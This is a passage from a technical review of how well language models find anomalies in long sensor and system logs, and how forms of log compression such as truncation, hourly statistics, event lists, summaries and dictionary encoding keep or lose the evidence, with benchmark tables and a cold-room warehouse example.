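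Yen and colleagues built six state-tracking tasks and six pattern-learning tasks, took recall tasks from existing benchmarks, and tested 30 models. As inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, recall stayed fairly steady overall, while state tracking declined. Pattern learning improved at first in some strong models, then declined.

The table gives scores in standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths. The last row gives the scores of a naive strategy, such as assuming that nothing has changed since the start.

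| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 | Pattern learning, 8,000 | Pattern learning, 64,000 | Pattern learning, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
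| Naive strategy | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

A model can score well on recall and still track state poorly. Gemma scored 100.0% on recall at 8,000 tokens and 99.1% at 128,000, but at 128,000 its state tracking was slightly worse than the naive strategy. At 512,000 tokens, which is about a day and a half of the warehouse log, even the leading closed models often did no better than naive strategies on three of the state-tracking tasks.

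The type of change also mattered. In one task, models tracked piles of coins through a log of additions, removals and swaps. In shorter logs, scores fell by as much as half when most of the changes were swaps. In another task, models had to track buy and sell orders in a market. Listing the orders in reverse usually changed scores by less than three points, so the models may not have been following the sequence step by step. This is worrying for logs in which the order of two events can decide the diagnosis.

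Reasoning at greater length didn't solve the problem. Some models wrote out every swap and reached their token limit before giving an answer. On a market-prediction task, gpt-oss-120b concluded from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the data and ignored the rest. Several models improved when their reasoning limit was raised from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, but they didn't improve further at 32,000.

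These results apply only partly to a real monitor, because the researchers told models not to use code on the state-tracking tasks and limited how much they could reason. A short program that updates a table after every swap would track the thermometers without error, however long the log. The results are therefore a reason not to make a model track changes by reading, but they don't show that a model with a database would fail.

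A filter that keeps only the suspicious lines shortens the prompt, but it also removes the ordinary nights, and the model needs many of those to learn what the compressor normally does. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash both did better with 64,000 tokens of examples than with 8,000. Software could instead calculate the compressor's normal range from the full log.

### Looking up a reading after a calculation

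Reasoning beforehand can also make information harder for a model to find. In *RecaLLM*, Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) had models look up the value for a key in a long list of keys and values. The prompt named the key in one version of the task, while in the other the model first had to work out the key by solving a mathematics problem.

Monitoring questions often take two steps to answer. A technician might ask how much current the compressor drew when the cold room was warmest. The model must first find when the room was warmest and then find the compressor's reading for that moment.

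The table shows how often models gave the correct value. Short inputs ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and long ones from 64,000 to 128,000.

| Model | Direct lookup, short | Lookup after reasoning, short | Direct lookup, long | Lookup after reasoning, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 25.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, with extended reasoning | 72.9% | 53.4% | 37.0% | 14.9% |

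The models solved the mathematics reliably, so wrong keys were not the main cause of the errors. To check this, the researchers interrupted models that had found the right key and gave them the key again with the exact start of the matching entry, so that they only had to copy the rest. On short inputs, Llama copied it correctly in only 40.7% of cases, compared with 80.6% when it looked the value up directly. In one example, Qwen3 worked out the correct key, 2880, and received the start of that entry, but then wrote a value that did not belong to it.

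Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the model's own reasoning acts as a distractor. In their method, the model can write a special marker to retrieve a passage from the input. Software then restricts it to text copied exactly from the input or its own earlier output until it writes a closing marker. They trained two models to do this on inputs of at most 10,000 tokens. With this training, Qwen2.5's score on lookups after mathematics rose from 23.0% to 97.6% on short inputs and from 7.5% to 86.3% on long ones.

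Training can therefore reduce this failure, at least in models of this size. In a warehouse, this kind of copying would prevent a model from inventing a temperature, but the model could still quote the right sensor on the wrong day. A database lookup would serve the same purpose for structured readings.

This experiment also shows that evidence is much easier to find when it stands out. The same Llama model recited at least 83% of the evidence in every test by Du and colleagues, who surrounded the evidence with essays. On long inputs of near-identical keys and values, which look much more like sensor readings, only 25.5% of its direct lookups were correct.

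### When search finds only some of the facts

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, "retrieval" mainly means a search that runs before the model reads anything, so the title doesn't necessarily contradict these results. Software divides documents into fragments, ranks them by how close their meaning is to the question, and gives the model only the top few, so the model can't reason from a fact that the search leaves out.

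Banerjee and colleagues tested such a search on 609 news articles, using 2,255 questions that each required two to four facts. The ten highest-ranked fragments contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. In a diagnosis, the search could find the rise in temperature and the open door but miss the compressor.

For 50 of the questions, they then compared answers based on the search results with answers based on whole articles. For the latter, the model received every article that contained a necessary fact, along with 20 others.

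| Model | Correct with 10 fragments | Correct with 200 fragments | Correct with whole articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

The comparison favours whole articles, because models given whole articles were guaranteed to get the right ones, while models using search had to find them among all 609. A fairer test used the same 11 research papers in both conditions. All five models still scored higher when they read the papers in full than when they used search, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the test had only 38 answerable questions.

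The results don't show that reading works well either. The researchers also required models to cite every line that their answers depended on. With whole articles, GPT-5 answered 86% of questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and met the citation requirement on only 28%. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 82% and 8%. A technician can't easily check a correct diagnosis when half the evidence is missing.

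Asking for citations may still help. It raised Sonnet's accuracy on whole articles from 68% to 82%, a gain of seven answers out of 50. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, and Gemini's fell from 80% to 78%, a difference of one answer. Citing lines before answering resembles the recite-first method on a smaller scale.

Search is less of a problem for sensor readings than for text, because a database query for every cold-room event between 02:00 and 04:00 returns all of them, without ranking them by similarity. Similarity search would matter more for maintenance notes, where one technician writes "compressor tripped" and another writes "unit dead again". But even an exact query can return one necessary fact and miss the others if it covers only the door.

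### A chain of 128 steps

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) seems to be evidence against the idea that models lose track during long reasoning. The researchers gave 16 open models chains of rules such as "If A then B" and "If B then C", with random names in place of the letters. They told each model that the first item was true and asked whether the last one was. At 128 steps, 14 of the 16 models answered at least 95% of the questions correctly.

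But the correct answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a program that ignored the rules and replied "True" every time would have scored 100%. The researchers acknowledge that their answer labels were unbalanced.

Another part of the test used a five-step chain and added a statement that contradicted one of the middle steps, which changed the expected answer to "Indeterminate". Six of the seven models tuned to give short, direct answers scored 0%, and the seventh scored 0.3%. These models generally kept answering "True". The best of the models that reason before answering scored 72.5%.

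Some of the seven models made mistakes when the researchers surrounded a four-step chain with many irrelevant rules, so they were not all giving the same reply regardless of the prompt. The researchers also never instructed the models to answer "Indeterminate" when statements contradicted each other, which may have made that part of the test unfairly hard. Even so, the near-perfect scores at 128 steps don't establish that the models followed each step.

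Faulty equipment often produces contradictory readings. For example, a cold room may keep warming with its door shut and its compressor running, and a model that reasons only from the door and the compressor may report that nothing is wrong. The prompts in the contradiction test were very short, so compressing the log would not fix this kind of failure.

### How small errors add up

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The rule chains were short texts with explicit links, and a model could reach the right answer without following the links. The cup swaps had no such shortcut, because a model that missed one relevant swap could put a ball under the wrong cup. The news questions required only a few facts, so finding them in the search mattered more than being able to carry out a long calculation. Model size also matters, since the steepest losses in the tests with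 filler text and with lookups after reasoning came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The number of dependent steps also affects what a test can detect. Suppose a diagnosis takes 20 steps, each relying on the one before, and a model gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance of completing all 20 is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete about two thirds of these 20-step diagnoses, while a model at 99% would complete 82%. A needle test checks something close to a single step, where the difference between 98% and 99% is easy to miss, even though it lowers the completion rate by 15 percentage points over 20 steps.

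The 128-step result is surprising by the same calculation. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step would complete about 8% of such chains, and completing 95% would require about 99.96% accuracy per step. Small open models may be that reliable on simple "if–then" rules, but the test's correct answer is always "True", so the result could also come from a shortcut.

Real errors aren't fully independent. A model that misunderstands how the sensors are named may fail at many steps for the same reason, and one that checks its work may catch a mistake before it affects later steps. In *Reasoning Shift*, models checked their answers less when the prompt contained more irrelevant text, which makes them less likely to catch mistakes.

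Better search alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for a diagnosis with many dependent steps. Shortening the prompt may make each step more reliable, but having software do some of the steps leaves fewer for the model to get wrong. If a program put the events in order, tracked the thermometers and calculated the compressor's normal range, the model might have 5 steps left instead of 20. If it still got each step right 98% of the time, its chance of getting them all right would rise from 67% to 90%.

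## Which anomalies survive which kind of compression

Shortening a prompt helps a model diagnose a fault only if the evidence remains, and the compression factor is a poor predictor of whether it does. Replacing the warehouse log with hourly counts shrinks it 60-fold and still shows that a sensor stopped reporting. Keeping only the last 2.9 days shrinks the log about 7-fold, but removes the evidence of the same fault if it happened in the first two weeks.

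### Compression cannot add information

Let A stand for whatever went wrong in the cold room, X for the full log and Z for the compressed one. If the compressor works only from the log, then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This rule, the data processing inequality, applies to every compressor, from a line counter to the most capable LLM. The two sides are equal only when the compressed log keeps all the information about the fault that the full log contains.

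An LLM's summary may include general knowledge that isn't in the log, such as how compressors usually fail. That knowledge was in the model before it processed the log, so it adds no information about the particular night the log records. Learning more about that night would require another source, such as the maintenance notes.

Compression can discard information without changing the answer to a particular question. Let X be the original log, Z the compressed log and f(X) the correct answer. Compression does no harm to that answer if some procedure g gives g(Z) = f(X) for every log that could occur. For example, a cold-room thermometer should send 288 readings a day. If the compressed log keeps hourly counts, subtracting their total for day 9 from 288 gives the exact number of missed readings, unless the system logged some readings twice. The same counts can't be used to find the day's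 highest temperature.

### Before anyone knows the question

Tirmazi and colleagues analysed compaction as a single message from Alice to Bob. The standard example is the INDEX problem, in which Alice has a string of n bits and Bob needs to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a set of lecture notes, covers this problem in detail.

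Suppose Alice sends Bob only n − 1 bits about an n-bit string. There are 2ⁿ possible strings but only 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible messages, so at least two strings produce the same message. If Bob needs a bit on which those two strings differ, he will be wrong for one of them. Accepting some errors doesn't help much. For random strings of at least a few hundred bits, a message a tenth as long as the string leaves Bob wrong at least one time in eight on average.

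The problem becomes trivial if Bob sends the first message. He needs only 19 bits to specify one of the warehouse's 362,880 readings, and Alice can then tell him in one bit whether that reading was within its limits.

Real logs are easier to compress than random strings because most readings are normal. If only 100 of the warehouse's readings were outside their limits, Alice could list their positions in about 1,900 bits, and Bob could check whether any given reading was one of them. But this works only because the operator set the limits beforehand. The list wouldn't help Bob answer questions about drift or a thermometer stuck at 4.00 °C.

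The same limit applies to a model's working memory. To write each new token, an LLM uses vectors stored for all the earlier ones, and developers save memory by discarding or merging some of these vectors. In *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, Haris and Onak (2025) proved that the memory must grow in proportion to the number of tokens unless the data has a structure that the method can exploit. In their proof, Alice encodes her bits in the stored vectors and Bob recovers one with a chosen query. Sensor logs have plenty of structure, since most readings resemble the previous ones. But an anomaly departs from that structure, so a method that relies on it may lose the anomaly first.

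Experiments on ordinary text support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) tested texts shortened to suit one known question by asking other questions about them. On MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions, several methods beat random deletion on the known question, but none had a detectable average advantage on the others. The methods helped with another question only when it depended on the same evidence as the known one. A log shortened to explain why the cold room was warm may therefore be no better than a random sample for answering a later question about the loading dock.

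Researchers can estimate how much information a summary keeps, but the estimates are coarse. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) reports that larger models write summaries with more information about the source, although the gain levelled off at about 3 billion parameters on one set of financial documents. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of documents compared, which is 4.4 bits for 21 daily logs. A summary might score near that maximum just by including the date, which identifies the log, and still omit that night's fault.

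### Five anomalies in six forms

The table shows which of the cold room's five kinds of anomaly survive each form of compression. An anomaly is marked "kept" if a careful analyst could still infer it from the compressed log, even if an LLM might not. The hourly statistics are the count, minimum, maximum and mean of each sensor's readings. The event list contains every reading outside fixed limits and every change of state, such as a door opening or a compressor stopping.

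| Form of the log | Single extreme reading | Wrong order | Missing event | Slow drift | Abnormal combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation to the last 2.9 days | If recent | If recent | If recent | Mostly lost | If recent |
| Lossless encoding | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Hourly counts | Lost | Lost | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Hourly statistics | Kept | Lost within an hour | Kept | Kept | Partly kept |
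| Exact event list | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost until it crosses a limit | Mostly lost |
| Daily LLM summaries | Likely | Uncertain | Unlikely | Unlikely | Uncertain |

Truncation preserves a brief anomaly only if it falls in the last 2.9 days, the part of the log that is kept. If every day is equally likely, the chance of that is about one in seven. Drift survives less well because those days lack the healthy readings from the start of the log.

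Hourly statistics lose the order of events within the hour. If the defrost heater starts at 02:10 and the compressor stops at 02:20, the statistics show only that both changed state between 02:00 and 03:00. They are better at revealing a stuck thermometer, whose hourly minimum and maximum both stay at exactly 4.00 °C for 48 hours. They can also show the room warming with the door shut and the compressor running, but only if the warming lasts long enough to raise the mean from one hour to the next.

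The event list has the opposite strengths. It keeps the order of the heater and compressor events, as far as five-minute readings can establish it, but it omits the stuck thermometer because its readings never cross a limit. It also omits missing readings, because the log has no line to copy.

The entries for LLM summaries are judgements, since the result depends on the model and its instructions. A reading of 40 °C is easy to notice, but a drift of 0.1 °C a day is almost invisible in a single day's log. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of financial reports, describes an ordinary prompt that has the model choose the facts that seem most important, and an alternative that also has it keep the comparison or caveat needed to interpret each fact. For example, 4.8 °C in the cold room looks routine by itself, but it is a warning sign if the temperature is rising with the door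 shut and the compressor running.

An overall figure for information kept would hide which kinds of anomaly were lost. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that *AOI*, their system for diagnosing and repairing cloud software, removed 72.4% of the context while preserving 92.8% of the diagnostic information. An operator might never notice the missing 7.2% if it were spread thinly over many faults, but if it contained all the evidence of one kind of fault, the system would miss that fault every time.

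### A spike that lasts one minute

Suppose a thermometer reports every minute, as the common sensors in the hotel network do. It reads 4 °C all day except for one reading of 24 °C.

- The mean for that hour rises by 20 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.33 °C.
- The mean for the day rises by 20 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 0.014 °C.
- The maximum for both the hour and the day is 24 °C.

Suppose the temperature is steady at 4 °C except for one minute at 24 °C. The hourly mean rises to 4.33 °C, which a door opening could easily explain, and the change in the daily mean disappears if the software prints one decimal place. The maximum preserves the spike's full height but not its length. Forty minutes at 24 °C would give the same maximum but an hourly mean of 17.3 °C, so the maximum and the mean together show both height and length, provided the temperature was otherwise steady.

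A maximum also keeps only the largest value. If a faulty reading was 7 °C, and an open door warmed the room to 9 °C later in the same hour, the maximum would be 9 °C with or without the fault.

The warehouse's sensors report every five minutes, so a one-minute spike has a one in five chance of entering the log. If it falls between two readings, no analysis can recover it from that thermometer's log, even if the log is complete.

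### A recovery that slows by 1% a day

Now suppose that on day 1 the cold room takes 30 minutes to return to 4 °C after someone closes the door, and that this recovery time grows by 1% a day as the cooling weakens. By day 21 it has grown 20 times:

30 × 1.01²⁰ ≈ 36.6 minutes

Recovery takes 22% longer. If the operator considers anything under 45 minutes normal, all 21 daily summaries can correctly describe the recovery as normal. At this rate, recovery time would not exceed 45 minutes until day 42.

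The trend would be visible if each summary gave the average recovery time instead of the word "normal". Comparing one day with the next isn't enough, because the daily increase is only about 18 seconds. But suppose the daily averages also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, about five times the daily increase. A straight line fitted to all 21 averages would still rise by about 0.33 minutes a day, with a standard error of only 0.05. The averages themselves would take fewer than 100 tokens. (A chain of summaries that each replace the last could lose the early ones.)

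Recovery time records this fault far better than hourly temperature statistics do, but someone has to think of measuring it. If the room cools steadily from 9 °C to 4 °C within one hour, the slower recovery on day 21 raises that hour's mean by only about 0.3 °C compared with day 1. Leaving the door open slightly longer would have the same effect.

### Dictionary encoding of system logs

Lossless encoding keeps all five anomalies, but an LLM can find them only if it understands the encoded log. Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues tested part of this ability on the logs of 14 computer systems. Their algorithm works in five steps:

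1. It splits the log into words at the spaces.
2. It looks for repeated sequences of words, starting with the longest it allows and working down to pairs.
3. At each length, it takes the most frequent sequences first and skips any that overlap with those it has already chosen.
4. It replaces a sequence with a short numbered code if this saves tokens after counting the dictionary entry.
5. It puts the dictionary in the system prompt and the encoded log in the user's prompt.

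The token-saving condition in step 4 can be rearranged to show how often a sequence of S tokens must occur before a code of M tokens is worthwhile:

f > (S + M) ÷ (S − M)

Replacing an 8-token sensor name with a 4-token code shortens the log if the name occurs at least four times. Giving a 4-token temperature the same kind of code never saves tokens, however often the temperature occurs, because the code is no shorter. If the algorithm shortened only the names in the warehouse log, each line would shrink by 20%, from 20 tokens to 16. It could save more by finding longer repeated sequences.

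The researchers then tested whether models could decode the compressed logs. In the first experiment, they gave a code to each of the logs' known templates, which are the fixed wording of each type of message. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet restored 99.4% of lines exactly, and Amazon's Nova Premier restored 92.4%. With a larger dictionary of 626 templates for a full log of 100,314 lines, Claude still restored 96.9% exactly.

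In the second experiment, Claude decoded logs that the algorithm had encoded. The researchers scored Claude's output on Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. An exact copy scores 1. The table shows five of the 14 logs.

| Log | Tokens removed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH (remote logins) | 60–80% | 0.980 |
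| HDFS (distributed storage) | 10–20% | 0.963 |
| Apache (web server) | 60–80% | 0.925 |
| HPC (high-performance computing) | 20–50% | 0.823 |
| Thunderbird (supercomputer) | 20–50% | 0.660 |

Twelve of the 14 logs scored above 0.9. The amount of compression explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, and the content of the logs mattered more. The Thunderbird log, for example, contains long lists of machine names such as "an16 an17 an18", so many dictionary entries differed only in their numbers and had no surrounding words to help Claude tell them apart.

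*SepSeq* (2026) points out that long sequences of numbers contain little redundancy, so a small copying error can change the answer. Giving the model a calculator doesn't prevent this if the model must first copy the numbers from its prompt.

The dictionary study tested only decoding and never had a model look for an anomaly in an encoded log. Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues argue that decoding is the stricter test, because a model may understand a log and still make mistakes writing it out. That argument is weaker for anomalies. If Claude changed a single "4.00" to "40.0", its decoded copy would score almost perfectly but contain a false alarm. Decoding also deals with one code at a time, while detecting drift requires comparing readings thousands of lines apart.

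### Noticing that something is missing

When a log preserves a gap, the model still has to notice it. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers deleted, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to software on GitHub. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have solved every case.

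The table gives F1 scores. In the last row, the researchers had put a "missing line" marker in each gap.

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Software changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with extended reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
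| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with gaps marked | 87.4 | 97.7 | 64.9 | 83.3 |

Models found added text much more easily than deleted text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on software changes. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. The improvement with markers supports this explanation, though a marker also shows the model where to look.

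Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging for log monitoring, where a model may have to find one missing reading among thousands.

A later test had much better results on two of the three kinds of document. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce published benchmarks, including this one, from two different descriptions. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on number sequences with both descriptions, after the researchers split the work into smaller chunks and reran some of them. In the initial runs, the combined scores for all three kinds of document were 58.6 and 71.3.

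Software changes remained difficult, with scores of 23.4 and 44.7. Claude found more than 90% of the missing lines, but it listed an average of 26 lines per document with one description and 13 with the other, when fewer than four were missing. A monitor with this fault would raise more false alarms than real ones.

In these tests the model could compare against a complete original, which a monitor lacks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a case without one in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Their models read the transcript of a medical consultation and checked a note about it. The models rated notes with an added or altered fact below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, but rated notes with a missing fact below it only 50% to 63% of the time. Guessing would have achieved 50%.

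Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, but this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version detected 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of notes without omissions. Another detected 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%.

Models have similar trouble when they have to think of the missing items themselves. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters recovered only 10% to 15% of the entries missing from lists of acceptable answers. A leading model proposed more additions, but its detection rate for real omissions was statistically indistinguishable from its false-alarm rate.

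Missing readings are much easier to find when sensors report on a schedule, because the schedule lists every reading that should occur. Ordinary software can compare the log with the schedule and write a line such as "02:05, cold-room thermometer, no reading" for each gap. The model can then read that line rather than having to notice the gap itself, as with the markers in the poems. A single line with a start and end time could cover a longer outage.

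This doesn't work for sensors that report only when something happens, like the door contacts in the hotel network. Silence from a door contact may mean a fault or simply that the door has stayed closed. The frame counter in each hotel record can't reveal a complete sensor failure, because it shows lost messages only when a later one arrives.

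## What tests on sensor data and system logs show

No published study appears to have tested compression directly by giving a model several weeks of sensor events, first in full and then compressed, and comparing which anomalies it found. The nearest comparisons use shorter records, software logs or questions that aren't about anomalies.

### Four weeks of activities, with and without a summary

Ouyang and Srivastava (2024), in *LLMSense*, came closest to testing long sensor logs. They had models use four weeks of records per person to judge whether 16 older people had cognitive impairment. The models read a hand-labelled list of 11 kinds of daily activity and when they occurred, rather than the sensor data itself, so much of the compression took place before the test began.

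Ouyang and Srivastava then had Llama 2 13B, now a very old model, make its diagnosis either from the full list or from its own summary of the list. With summaries, it was more accurate, more consistent over five trials and less often undecided. The researchers show the size of the gain only in a chart.

The full lists could exceed 5,000 tokens. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) reports a context window of 4,096 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. If the larger version had the same limit, some of the full lists did not fit, and the test gives little evidence of how well a model reads a list that does fit.

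GPT-3.5 was right 76% of the time on this task. But 12 of the 16 people had Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, so a program that called everyone impaired would have been right 75% of the time.

In a second task, models had to judge whether anyone was in an office from readings such as carbon dioxide, light and noise. They received the last 30 minutes of readings and information from the previous 3 to 24 hours. Adding history generally helped, but more history was not always better. Choosing the history separately for each case raised accuracy to 87.5%.

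### Raw readings against statistics

Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi America made a more direct comparison on sensor readings in *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025). They simulated an air-conditioning system for ten days, with nine sensors reporting every hour. They added refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters, some of which overlapped. For each hour, a model received a recent stretch of data and had to decide whether the latest hour was abnormal.

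The data came as a table of raw readings, as eight statistics per sensor (such as the minimum, mean and trend), or as both. Some prompts also included reference data from normal operation. A 36-hour window has 324 raw readings (36 for each of nine sensors) or 72 statistics, so using only the statistics compressed the data mildly, by a factor of about 4.5. The table shows some results for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model.

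| Data in the prompt | Reference data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Raw and statistics | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Raw and statistics | Statistics | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Raw | None | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Raw | Raw | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Simple rules, no LLM | – | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that LLMs work best with statistics, and the F1 scores seem to support them. But the results for the simple rules reveal a problem. Let π be the share of hours that were faulty and a the share that were false alarms. Because the rules missed no faults, false alarms were their only errors:

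- accuracy = 1 − a = 0.73, so a = 0.27
- precision = π ÷ (π + a) = 0.73, so π = 0.73

The faulty hours and the false alarms add up to 100% of the hours, so the rules flagged every hour, or nearly every hour given rounding. A detector that always raised an alarm would get the same scores, with a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.84.

The best LLM setting was hardly different. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 99% of both the faulty hours and the normal ones. The lowest-ranked setting, which used raw readings and raw reference data, flagged 84% of the faulty hours and about 76% of the normal ones. It was the only one of the 12 LLM settings whose precision was higher than the share of hours that were faulty.

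F1 ranked the settings almost in reverse because it ignores normal hours that a detector correctly does not flag. Still, the results are weak evidence for raw readings, because the test had only about 55 normal hours and the raw setting's advantage comes to about a dozen of them. The raw setting also missed 16% of the faulty hours.

### Windows of 24, 36 and 48 hours

Lee and colleagues also varied how much history the models received, this time using statistics.

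| Window | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | GPT-4.1-nano precision | GPT-4.1-nano recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 36 hours | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 48 hours | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

One suggested explanation is that 24 hours of data may give too little context and 48 hours may dilute the signs of a fault. But a detector that flags nearly everything has a precision close to the share of faulty hours in the test, and that share depends on which hours the test includes.

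A 24-hour window fills after one day, which leaves 216 of the 240 hours to judge. A 36-hour window leaves 204. If the system was healthy during the 12 hours that only the 24-hour test included, both tests had the same number of faulty hours. If that number was 149, the faulty share was 149 ÷ 216 = 0.69 in the 24-hour test and 149 ÷ 204 = 0.73 in the 36-hour test, which match the precisions in the table. The apparent benefit of a 36-hour window may therefore have nothing to do with how the models used the extra history.

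The models did better at naming the type of fault. About 29% of the correct labels were positive, so flagging every fault type every time would give a precision of 0.29. GPT-4.1-nano scored exactly that when it checked for each type in a separate call. GPT-4o reached a precision of 0.48 with a recall of 0.94, so it was using some information from the data. But every prompt contained both raw readings and statistics, so these results don't show which of the two helped more.

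Another experiment lasted 20 days, nearly as long as the warehouse log. A filter blockage recurred several times, and after each cycle the researchers added the correct labels to the next prompt. Most models kept reporting faults during a long fault-free period, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. GPT-4o, given only raw readings, recovered to 100% accuracy in that period but then missed the final fault.

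### Fewer points from the same series

There is better evidence that shortening numerical data can help a model. *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (Zhou and Yu, 2024) used interpolation to reduce series of 1,000 values to 300. Four models had to list the time ranges that contained anomalies, such as values outside the normal range, a changed rhythm or a reversed trend. The models consistently did better with the shorter series, although the GPT model's performance dropped less than the others' on the longer ones.

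Both conditions used the same series, so the comparison is fairer than one between short and long recordings. But most of the data were synthetic, the models are old, and the researchers found no evidence that LLMs could recognise subtle real-world anomalies.

The series were also short. A thermometer in the warehouse logs 1,000 readings in about three and a half days. Reducing them to 300 would leave one value every 17 minutes, which could flatten or skip a single reading of 40 °C. Zhou and Yu's anomalies generally lasted for an interval, so they were more likely to remain visible after the reduction.

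The models usually did even better when they received a chart of the series instead of numbers. A chart can also show a long series in a small space. However, the two commercial models were worse at detecting changes in rhythm from charts than from text.

Smart-home data are closer to the warehouse log because they combine many devices. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on sequences of 20 to 4,732 device events. The anomalies included a tap left running and a humidifier that was on while the humidity kept falling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57.8% of the time on anomalies that required following events over time, and 66.1% of the time on those visible in a single snapshot.

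To shorten the sequences, the researchers removed repeated readings and gradual adjustments, keeping only the first and last of each run. They apparently did this to normal sequences before inserting the anomalies, so the compression could not have removed them. In a real log, the same step could hide a missing event. For example, if software deletes the repeated readings from a steady thermometer, a half-hour gap looks the same whether or not the thermometer was working.

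### Log sequences of a few hundred tokens

Some of the highest scores in anomaly detection come from software logs. Li, Wang and Lu compared many ways of training models to label log sequences as normal or abnormal. They used logs from two supercomputers, BGL and Thunderbird, and a storage system, HDFS, all of which also appeared in earlier tests. The table shows average F1 scores for five of the trained models.

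| Model | Context window (tokens) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 512 | 98.27% |
| DeBERTa | 512 | 98.29% |
| BART | 1,024 | 97.78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 99.13% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 131,072 | 99.17% |

Li and colleagues do not state how long their sequences were. But RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which can read only 512 tokens, scored within one percentage point of a model that can read 256 times as many. So the sequences were probably short, or at least their first few hundred tokens were usually enough to classify them. In the warehouse log, 512 tokens would cover about 25 events, or two minutes.

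The base-rate problem in the Hitachi study doesn't seem to explain these scores. On Thunderbird, a model trained with one method detected every abnormal sequence with a precision of 80%, so at most 80% of the sequences were abnormal. Most of the other trained models had a precision of about 96%, which is higher than they would get by flagging every sequence.

Training on labelled examples accounted for most of the difference in performance. Prompting a model without training it gave average F1 scores of only 58% to 61%, even when the prompt included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The study did not vary the length of the sequences or compress them, so its results don't show how any of these models would handle a long log.

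### Build logs, full and reduced

The best direct comparison of full and reduced logs uses software build logs. When a programmer changes code, an automated service builds and tests it and records each step. *LogDx-CI* (Oin, 2026) collected 35 failed runs from GitHub, with logs of 27 to over 200,000 lines, and compared 11 ways of presenting them to a model. The model had to diagnose the cause of each failure, and its score combined several measures, including whether it named the right type of failure and quoted valid evidence.

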